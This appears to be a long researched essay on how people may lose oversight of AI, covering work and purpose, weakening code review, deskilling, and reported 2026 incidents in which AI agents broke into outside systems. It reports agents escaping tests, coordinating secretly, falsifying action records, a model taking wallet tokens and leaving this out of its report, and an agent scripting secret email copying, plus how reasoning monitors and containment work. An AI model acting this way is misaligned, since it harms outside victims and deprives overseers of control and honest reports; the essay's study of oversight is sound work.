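His distinction between tasks and government is useful, but handing over tasks can turn into handing over government. Suppose a city council votes on who qualifies for public housing and an AI system decides each application. The council still governs as long as its members can understand and overturn the decisions. If they no longer can, the system in effect decides who gets a home, although nobody voted to give it that power. This is how Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence, and a rule against deliberately handing over government would not prevent it.

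Castro quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had a similar worry that within 5 to 20 years nobody would understand finance, politics or science any more. Amodei accepts that AI should not build its own successors without meaningful human supervision or understanding, but AFP noted that he did not say where the limit should be. Anthropic had said in its share prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September.

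### Whether life without work can have a purpose

Amodei's point that people may want to keep some activities for themselves concerns purpose more than power. The economist John Maynard Keynes raised the question of purpose in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that within a century people in advanced countries would be four to eight times as rich, and that a 15-hour working week might be enough. He thought their lasting problem would be how to use their free time to live "wisely and agreeably and well". He dreaded the adjustment, because people had spent countless generations learning to strive rather than to enjoy themselves.

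Keynes was roughly right about how much incomes would grow, but a typical full-time employee in a rich country still works more than twice as long as he predicted. One likely reason is that people judge their income by what others have, and Keynes thought the desire to have more than others might never be satisfied. This suggests that many people will keep working after they can afford to stop. But people have been able to keep working only because employers still wanted to pay them, which might change if AI did the same work better and more cheaply.

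In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work, arguing that most jobs are worse for people than they realise. He worries more about AI's effects outside the workplace, because if AI also cures diseases and settles scientific questions, people's efforts will no longer make much difference to anything important. He would prefer people to respond by building their lives largely around games, meaning any activities in which they accept unnecessary obstacles. For example, a climber who could take a cable car still values reaching the summit on foot.

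Games can give people skills, friends and goals, but they may not make people feel needed. A nurse who learns that a machine would have cared for her patients better has lost that feeling, and a pursuit such as mountaineering may not replace it.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a world where technology can do everything, so that even leisure loses its practical reasons. Someone who jogs to stay fit could take a pill instead, and a father teaching his daughter to read might know that a robot would do it better. Bostrom thinks much would still be worth having, including pleasure, activities people enjoy for their own sake and goals they set themselves. Some purposes would also depend on particular people. If a dying woman wants her brother to visit, no machine can go in his place. This partly answers the nurse's problem, although it may help people with close families more than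 people who live alone.

In November 2023, Bill Gates told the comedian Trevor Noah, on Noah's podcast, that a society where people worked three days a week would probably be fine, since there is more to life than jobs. Two months later he was less sure, and gave his own work as an example. On his own podcast, he told Sam Altman that working to eradicate malaria excited him, and that he would be confused if a machine told him to go play pickleball because it could do the job better.

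Elon Musk told the British prime minister Rishi Sunak in November 2023 that eventually nobody would need a job, and that finding meaning in life would be one of the challenges. In November 2025 he predicted that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years. He compared optional work to growing vegetables, which some people do for pleasure although they could buy them.

Gates and Musk already live in something like this future, since neither has needed to earn money for decades. Both have kept working, which shows that people can want to work for reasons other than pay. But both have had unusual power over what they work on, so their experience is poor evidence of how a former cashier would feel.

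### What happens when people stop working

In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the textile factory had closed and most families had lost their income. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed far fewer library books, and many of the men could barely account for how they spent the day. Jahoda later argued that a job provides more than pay: it also provides a daily routine, company, shared goals, status and regular activity.

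In 2009, Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined the results of more than 300 studies and found that, on average, 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of people in work. Some people lose their jobs because they are already unwell, but studies that followed people over time also found that their mental health got worse after they lost a job and better after they found one. The harm was greater in countries with weak unemployment benefits, so at least part of it probably came from losing money rather than purpose.

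By contrast, a 2021 study of about 8,000 older Americans by Ayse Yemiscigil and colleagues found that retiring increased people's sense of purpose. The gain was mostly among poorer people who left jobs they disliked. This supports Danaher's view that many people could find more purpose without their present jobs.

In 2014, Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found in German survey data that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, even though they were out of work both before and after. The researchers attributed the change to identity, because society expects people of working age, but not pensioners, to have a job. If AI left nearly everyone without paid work, that expectation might fade, and being without a job might become less painful.

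But retirees have advantages that people in such a future might lack. Most have pensions, many chose when to stop working, and all can look back on decades of being useful. Society also still needs people's work, so a retired plumber can help a neighbour. None of these studies can show how a 20-year-old would fare if she had never had a job and never expected anyone to need her work.

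## Whether people check less as AI works faster

People would lose influence sooner if they stopped checking AI's work while they could still overrule it. Norbert Wiener accused people of this kind of laziness in 1964 but gave no data. Researchers now have some data, mostly about programmers, whose tools record who approved each change to a program and whether they commented on it.

### Three reasons people might check less

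Automation bias can affect someone who has plenty of time to check. A pharmacist who thinks a computer's suggested dose is high may assume that the computer used information she doesn't have, and dispense the dose without looking it up. The bias depends partly on motivation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

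Attention can also fade when errors are rare, even in someone who distrusts the machine. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a supervisor who approves everything is right about the other 999, and each uneventful approval makes checking seem more like a waste of time. A more reliable machine makes this worse, because she sees even fewer errors.

Reviewers may also check less because they run out of time. If output grows by a factor of *m* and reviewing hours stay the same, the time available for each piece of work falls to 1/*m* of what it was. The causes can combine, since a reviewer with 40 changes waiting has more reason to trust the machine.

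### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. Before a change joins the main program, a colleague normally reads it and either approves it or asks for corrections.

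The average active developer wrote 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many. If developers had spent the same number of hours reviewing as before, the review time for each change would have fallen by about 52 per cent. The number of lines each developer changed grew by a factor of about 2.4, which would have cut the review time for each line by 58 per cent.

He and colleagues did not measure reviewing hours, so the calculation shows only the pressure on reviewers. To find out how reviewers responded, the researchers counted the reviews.

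| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Length of the median change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes that an automated tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The company was producing 3.1 times as many changes, so if these percentages apply to all of them, the total number that a person reviewed more than doubled, and the number that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds. But there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

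He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Those with the company's "created by AI" label were about as likely to get a human review as the others, but they drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging. These results point to overload more than to automation bias as the main cause, since automation bias should have made reviewers check AI's code less often than code people wrote. However, developers may have given AI different kinds of work, and reviewers may have trusted the automated review tools too much.

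Some of the decline also came from company policy, because late in the study the company began sending some changes through automated review and approval. Developers who didn't read a change because the company no longer asked them to weren't neglecting their jobs, though the company may have been negligent to stop asking.

The study's evidence is stronger on output than on review. The researchers estimated AI's effect on output by comparing each developer before and after adopting the tools. They could only describe the company-wide trend in reviews, which shows an association.

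Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the merged changes that people wrote with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that human review comments per line of code fell as output rose. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five AI agents received more comments on average than changes by people, even though they merged faster. All these results are also associations, because people choose which work to give to AI, and some of that work, such as correcting the spelling in a manual, may not need a reviewer.

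### Whether a flat error rate is reassuring

Fewer comments from reviewers did not lead to an obvious rise in errors at the company. Developers still merged most changes, though the share fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one also fell slightly. After merging AI's code, developers were more likely to submit a bug fix soon afterwards, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been doing more work in general rather than fixing the AI's mistakes.

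The share of changes that developers reverse can stay flat even as the share that are faulty grows. If 4 per cent of changes are faulty and developers later discover and reverse half of those, they reverse 2 per cent of all changes. If 8 per cent are faulty and developers discover and reverse only a quarter, they still reverse 2 per cent. People who have not read the code may well let more faults through and then find a smaller share of them.

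Customers soon complain when a program crashes, so a large increase in crashes would have been hard to miss. But a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Even if the share of faulty changes stayed the same, three times as many changes would produce about three times as many faults.

He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems right. The result suggests that the company could do without some of its earlier reviews, at least in the short run. To show that it had adapted safely, someone would have to take random samples of changes from before and after, examine both with equal care, and count the faults in each.

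### Letting agents act without approval

Programmers also decide how closely to supervise an agent while it works. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch the requests off. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how much freedom people gave it. According to The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent.

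Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps, compared with about 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy. A new user who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong.

This association has other possible explanations. Anthropic acknowledged, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may have been adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences. People who were unhappy with the agent may also have given up long before their 750th session. Frequent interruptions are also reassuring only if users interrupt at the right moments.

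Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. To test how people respond to dangerous requests, Anthropic's study used a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers for coding sessions and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

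Fading attention would produce that decline, but testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. The testers also had less to lose, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing human approval with an automated check in its own product, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. Even so, if programmers working on their own code caught three times the 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands that the testers caught, they would still miss most of them.

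### The case for selective supervision

The same users who approved nearly every command rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them. Reading a plan for a new payment system is probably a better use of a programmer's time than approving every command that lists the files in a folder. People may therefore be focusing on the decisions where their judgement matters most.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also supports this view. The company analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users with expert knowledge of the task let the agent take about 12 actions after each instruction, compared with 5 for novices. Yet when sessions ran into trouble, experts reached a verifiable success in 15 per cent of them and novices in 4 per cent.

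Delegating more can evidently accompany better results, but the study does not show that it caused them. Claude judged each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by what the user asked it to verify and by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. So a session that was going well could have made the user look more expert.

Automated checks can also catch what people miss. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in its study. In a blog post about the change, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not keep them safe. But he noted that the check still missed 11 per cent, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that it stopped attacks hidden in material the agent reads. A second automated check may also add less protection than the first,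 because similar models can overlook the same fault.

### Accepting wrong answers

Experiments outside programming give clearer evidence that people rely on AI when it is wrong. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) asked people to solve reasoning problems and let them consult an AI assistant. They controlled whether the assistant's answers were right. They ran three experiments with more than 1,300 participants in total, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026).

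Participants' accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the AI was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong, according to *The AI Mind Trick* in Brian's Newsletter. Because the researchers decided when the AI would be wrong, the experiments show that its wrong answers caused many of the mistakes. Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more gave in to it more, but this is only an association because the researchers didn't assign levels of trust.

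Following the AI could still be sensible on average. If it is right with probability *q*, access to it changes average accuracy by 25*q* − 15(1 − *q*) points, which is positive whenever *q* is above 37.5 per cent. The AI in these experiments was wrong half the time, so by this estimate people gained about 5 points overall. Daily AI News' *Cognitive surrender leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* quotes the researchers' view that such surrender is "not inherently irrational". But average accuracy doesn't reflect how serious the mistakes are, so a nurse who gets slightly more doses right may still do more harm if one of the remaining mistakes is fatal.

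In a 2025 study, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about how they used generative AI in their jobs. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about its work, while those more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. These findings are correlations between self-reports. Workers may have become confident in the AI because they had checked it many times and found it reliable, and someone who has stopped checking may not realise it.

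### Whether people lose the skill to check

People who neglect oversight can become unable to do it if they lose skills they no longer practise. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation could make systems harder to oversee for this reason. Colonoscopy provides one of the few direct tests. AI can mark possible growths in the bowel on the doctor's screen, so researchers can measure how well doctors find growths without the marks.

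Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known of these studies in a *Lancet* journal in 2025. They looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, and compared the three months before their clinics introduced AI with the three months after. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study was observational, and the patients may have been different in the later months.

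A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before that period and 27.2 per cent after it, a difference that could easily be chance. All the doctors went through the stages in the same order, so the trial wasn't randomised either.

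Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. If so, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the marks rather than forgotten how to look. Even a temporary loss could matter in a hospital that uses AI every day, because its doctors would have to work unaided when the system failed. The Norwegian trial counted only larger growths and included few experienced doctors, so it could have missed a small decline.

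Shen and Tamkin ran randomised experiments in 2026 with developers who were learning an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI left the developers worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors, which are the skills a reviewer needs.

### Keeping people attentive

OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of work done by models. He barely looked at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to address both losses. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help, much as a student defends a thesis. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it until they could.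 After repeated failures, their unit would lose permission to release anything.

The auditors would examine only a sample, so the work could stay modest. Nobody would have to know everything, as long as someone on the team understood each important part. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make researchers more careful, and Mosier's finding about accountability supports this. But people could also do well in an audit by rehearsing a good explanation, and an audit would not give an overloaded team more time.

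He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how closely, as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. This would at least make delegation a deliberate choice. It would take trials to show whether either measure keeps people attentive for months rather than only during an experiment.

### Telling neglect from sensible delegation

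When people review a smaller share of AI's work, this can be either neglect or sensible delegation. A review is worthwhile if the damage it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. Suppose one in 1,000 pieces of AI work still contains a fault after any automated checks, a reviewer would catch half of these faults, and each review costs $20 of her time. If a fault would do $2,000 of damage, a review prevents $1 of damage on average, so she is right to skip it. If a fault would do $1 million of damage, a review prevents $500 of damage on average, and skipping it is neglect.

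A company could measure *c* by planting known faults, some trivial and some serious, at random among real changes. Before release, it would remove any that reviewers missed. It could then give the same reviewers similar faults with a warning to look carefully, first in their usual time and then with unlimited time. If they still missed serious faults with unlimited time, they would be unable to check the work. If they caught them only with extra time, the company would have given them too much to review. If they caught them in their usual time once warned, they had been neglecting checks they could have made. If they already caught most of the serious faults in ordinary work, and kept doing so as output grew while they let more trivial ones through, they would be delegating sensibly.

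## Whether companies and governments are falling behind

Organisations can neglect oversight just as individual reviewers can. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into outsiders' computer systems, usually while the developers were testing the agents. The dates when each developer noticed and then told somebody help show whether it was unable to keep up or could have done more.

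### How long the companies took

| What happened | When | When the developer knew | When it told those affected or the public | Inability or neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Probably neglect |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems | May | Unclear | Confirmed in September | Too little known |
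| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late detection unclear; late warning neglect |
| An OpenAI model spent test tokens from a stranger's digital wallet | 26 June | 25 September | After 25 September | Mostly neglect |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Warning signs from late May; made the link on 20 July | By 21 July | Mostly neglect |
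| An OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September | Neglect, if California's account is right |

Anthropic and Google each took at least three months to disclose their first break-in. They may not have known about the break-ins sooner, so the delays don't prove that either company hid anything. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) traced Anthropic's cases to misconfigured tests, which a careful check beforehand would probably have caught. The Ukrainian news site Bzh.life, in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), described Google's case as the first known time an AI had left a controlled test and entered real systems by itself, but Anthropic's cases had started a month earlier and were not yet public in May.

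### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face attack has the fullest public record. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed by late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission and that one was using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after agents had caused an outage, a security team made repairs, and OpenAI resumed testing. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board. The break-in at Hugging Face began six days later.

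This can count as neglect even if no single employee was careless. One team had seen the agents communicating and another was repairing the damage, but nobody connected the two. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but used the weaker "could have" in the technical report it published the same day, which Axios quoted.

OpenAI also had a suitable monitoring tool but wasn't using it on these tests. The software reads models' written reasoning, and the company already ran it on most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it was using in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. By late August, though, its researchers had used the investigation's findings to improve their monitors, so the version available in early July might have done worse.

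OpenAI had a better reason for leaving off other safeguards. It wanted to know what its models could do at full strength, and it would have learned less from a test with every protection switched on. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT made the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around it. But a monitor that only reads a model's reasoning doesn't make the model less capable, so the purpose of the test didn't justify leaving one out.

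Once the attack was under way, its scale made it hard to follow. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Reading one message every ten seconds would have taken more than 190 hours, longer than the agents took to send them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained some falsified actions, so even a careful reader of them could have been misled in places. Still, a handful of messages would have been enough to show that the agents were communicating, when OpenAI meant them to work in isolation.

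OpenAI was able to stop the tests, and began to on 19 July, when a security alert finally led to a wider investigation. Hugging Face had already contained the attack and, on 16 July, announced it without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Norbert Wiener had warned about off switches that nobody knows when to press, but the machines he described were too fast for their owners, while people at OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first signs and the attack.

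Most of the evidence of neglect comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the company had responded. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though they wrote that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The company's admissions are good evidence of the lapses it admits, but it may have left out others. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reported that investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples.

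Labs may also no longer be able to prevent such escapes. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that current systems cannot guarantee containment, and reported that researchers think better security alone would not be enough. That may well be true of the next generation of agents. But a company that knows it cannot contain an agent can still decide not to run the test, or to run fewer agents for less time. Its inability to contain the agent excuses an escape only if it had good reason to think the test was safe.

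### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The government heard about it 84 days later, Tom's Hardware reported in *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

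OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament. Of those 84 days, then, up to 55 passed before OpenAI noticed the incident, and at least another 29 before it sent a warning.

The first period is hard to judge. OpenAI found the break-in while looking back through billions of agent runs, and Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, learned of it only because OpenAI wrote to it. Without that search, perhaps nobody would have known. But OpenAI chose to run billions of agent tasks, and it could have monitored them at the time.

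OpenAI said it spent the second period "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This is a weak excuse for delaying the first warning. A short message that the portal might have a security hole would have let the agency take it offline while OpenAI went on investigating. In July OpenAI had told Hugging Face within about a day of making the link, when Hugging Face had already announced the attack, whereas nobody but OpenAI knew about the Australian case.

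The warning then went to an inbox for tips from the public. Services Australia checked it once a day, and the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said that it attracted hoaxes. Staff found the email about 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the flaw on the fifth day and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on the ninth day, 93 days after the break-in, so the government was responsible for nine days of the delay. Staff spent some of that time on sensible checks, but reading an inbox once a day is a slow way to receive warnings about machines that can break in overnight.

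On 18 September a member of Gallagher's staff asked whether OpenAI might announce the breach. The agency's security chief texted that he would try to get OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about it unless both sides consented, Information Age reported. The portal was already offline by then, so waiting did not leave it exposed, but it did keep the public from hearing about a break-in at a government service.

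The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that Sam Altman had accepted the company's procedures had fallen short. Albanese set up a taskforce, and his government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

OpenAI published rules for disclosing incidents six days after it emailed Services Australia. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports under those rules. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a little investigation within twelve. Cases that affect an outsider go on a "Slow Track", which is probably why the Medicare break-in was not among the six. The slower track makes sense because publishing a flaw before its owner has repaired it would help other attackers. But it means the public may wait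 longest to hear about the incidents that matter most to people outside the company. Nothing in the rule justifies delaying a private warning to the victim.

### The cases nobody saw at the time

The case of the stranger's wallet is a small one, because the tokens the model took came from a test network and had no real value. According to Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether taking them would be wrong and the conclusion that it would do little harm. The model's final report did not mention the wallet, though the reasoning clearly showed what had happened. OpenAI found the case 91 days later, when it extended its monitoring to old records.

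California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. The state alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 losses of control although it had told investigators about more than 80. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

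One of them concerns the agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. California says OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours before people stepped in. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. If the complaint is accurate and this alert counted as severe, the company broke its new rule within a month of making it. It had also become much faster at noticing such activity. The agents in July had been active for days before OpenAI detected them.

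OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta support that claim. Such a widespread problem suggests that agents are difficult to contain, but it does not show that each company was doing its best, because competitive pressure could lead a whole industry to skip the same precautions.

### Monitoring that may stop working

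After the July attack, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in tests. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the rule covers all tool use. This closes the gap that mattered in July, but within weeks OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki was warning that monitoring written reasoning was becoming less reliable.

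The July agents' reasoning was easy to monitor by comparison. OpenAI found in retrospect that its monitors were "very effective" at flagging the agents, and Wijk and colleagues noted that agents that tried to falsify records of their actions made little effort to disguise their reasoning. If agents' reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor, OpenAI might be unable to catch a similar swarm, though it could have caught the one in July.

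Companies also struggle to explain misbehaviour after finding it. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour was caused by training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. If so, a safety measure caused a new fault. OpenAI disclosed this incident within a few weeks, far sooner than it had told Australia about Medicare.

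### Less time for tests and weaker promises

OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days for some safety tests. AI companies have since held some models back for longer. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release between February and June 2026, and OpenAI delayed Astra in August while it reviewed its safety practices, Axios reported. These dates don't show how much testing was done, because a company may also hold a model back while it repairs its own computers or waits for better detection of misuse. A fairer comparison would need the number of days outside testers had with each model and what access they had.

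Anthropic weakened a more important promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that ties stronger models to stronger safeguards. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). There is a serious argument for the change, which is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. But the leading companies are so close together that Anthropic could often say its lead was too small. Anthropic decided in advance that competition could outweigh a lack of safeguards, so the change was a choice rather than a result of inability or inattention.

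Outside grades for AI companies were poor even before the summer. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave no company higher than a C+ overall or a D for existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could threaten humanity. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and grades strictly by its own standard. Its grades are more useful for comparing companies than for judging how dangerous any of them is, and they do not reflect what the companies changed after July.

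### When the laws begin

| Place | What begins | When |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Power to enforce duties on general-purpose AI models | August 2026 |
| New York | The RAISE Act on frontier models | January 2027 |
| Australia | Government introduces an AI safety law | 2027 |
| European Union | Duties for the first group of high-risk systems, due in August 2026 before the postponement | December 2027 |
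| Illinois | Audits | 2028 |
| European Union | Duties for the second group, due in August 2027 before the postponement | August 2028 |

The first European postponement lasts 16 months. If the time horizon of the best models keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 16-fold in that time. That trend may not hold. The delay also matters less for rogue agents than that figure suggests, because the high-risk duties mostly protect people such as job applicants, whom software can reject unfairly without becoming more capable.

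Europe's powers over general-purpose models are more relevant to the summer's incidents. Companies' duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier enforcement might not have prevented the attack, because the law chiefly governs models that companies put on the European market, and the main attacker was a research model that OpenAI had not released.

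California's lawsuit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both of which existed long before AI agents, so part of the lag lies in how governments use their existing powers. The penalties are small, up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be at most $400,000. The court might count them differently, but an order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would matter much more to a company of that size.

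Other states also acted after the attack. Alabama had sent OpenAI a subpoena by late August, and Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Investigations like these can discourage future lapses, but they begin only after someone has been harmed.

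### What companies did before harm and after it

Most of the largest steps came after harm. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After disclosing its own break-ins, Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

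The August pause did not prevent the September escape, which came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Both pauses are evidence against the idea that companies ignore danger, because each delayed work that OpenAI wanted to do. But the escape suggests that the two-week pause in August was too short to make OpenAI's training reliably secure.

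Companies have sometimes acted before harm occurred. OpenAI held back Astra before the public could use it, although it did so because other models had already broken out. Anthropic says that its decision to postpone training its next model did not follow an incident, and that the delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reported. The repairs suggest that the company is making an effort, but they also mean that it had been developing some of the world's most capable models on systems with more than 18,000 known or undiscovered faults. Outsiders cannot judge whether that number is more reassuring or alarming without knowing how many of the faults were serious.

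The most promising change is that outsiders have begun to work inside the companies. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's who would check its safety practices and report incidents. METR's autumn study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving shows that such access can produce findings the public would not otherwise get. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could work secretly against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

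METR's part responds most directly to what went wrong in July. It will assess both alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so people who don't work for the company could see warning signs before an outsider is harmed. It is less clear whether they could act on those signs, because the role Amodei described involves checking and reporting, and the company would still decide whether to stop a run.

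## Whether the pace can be slowed in practice

A company may not want to stop a training run that outside evaluators have found dangerous, because stopping costs money and lets rivals get ahead. It may hurry even if it agrees with the evaluators about the danger.

### Why a developer that sees the danger may still hurry

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this problem with a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

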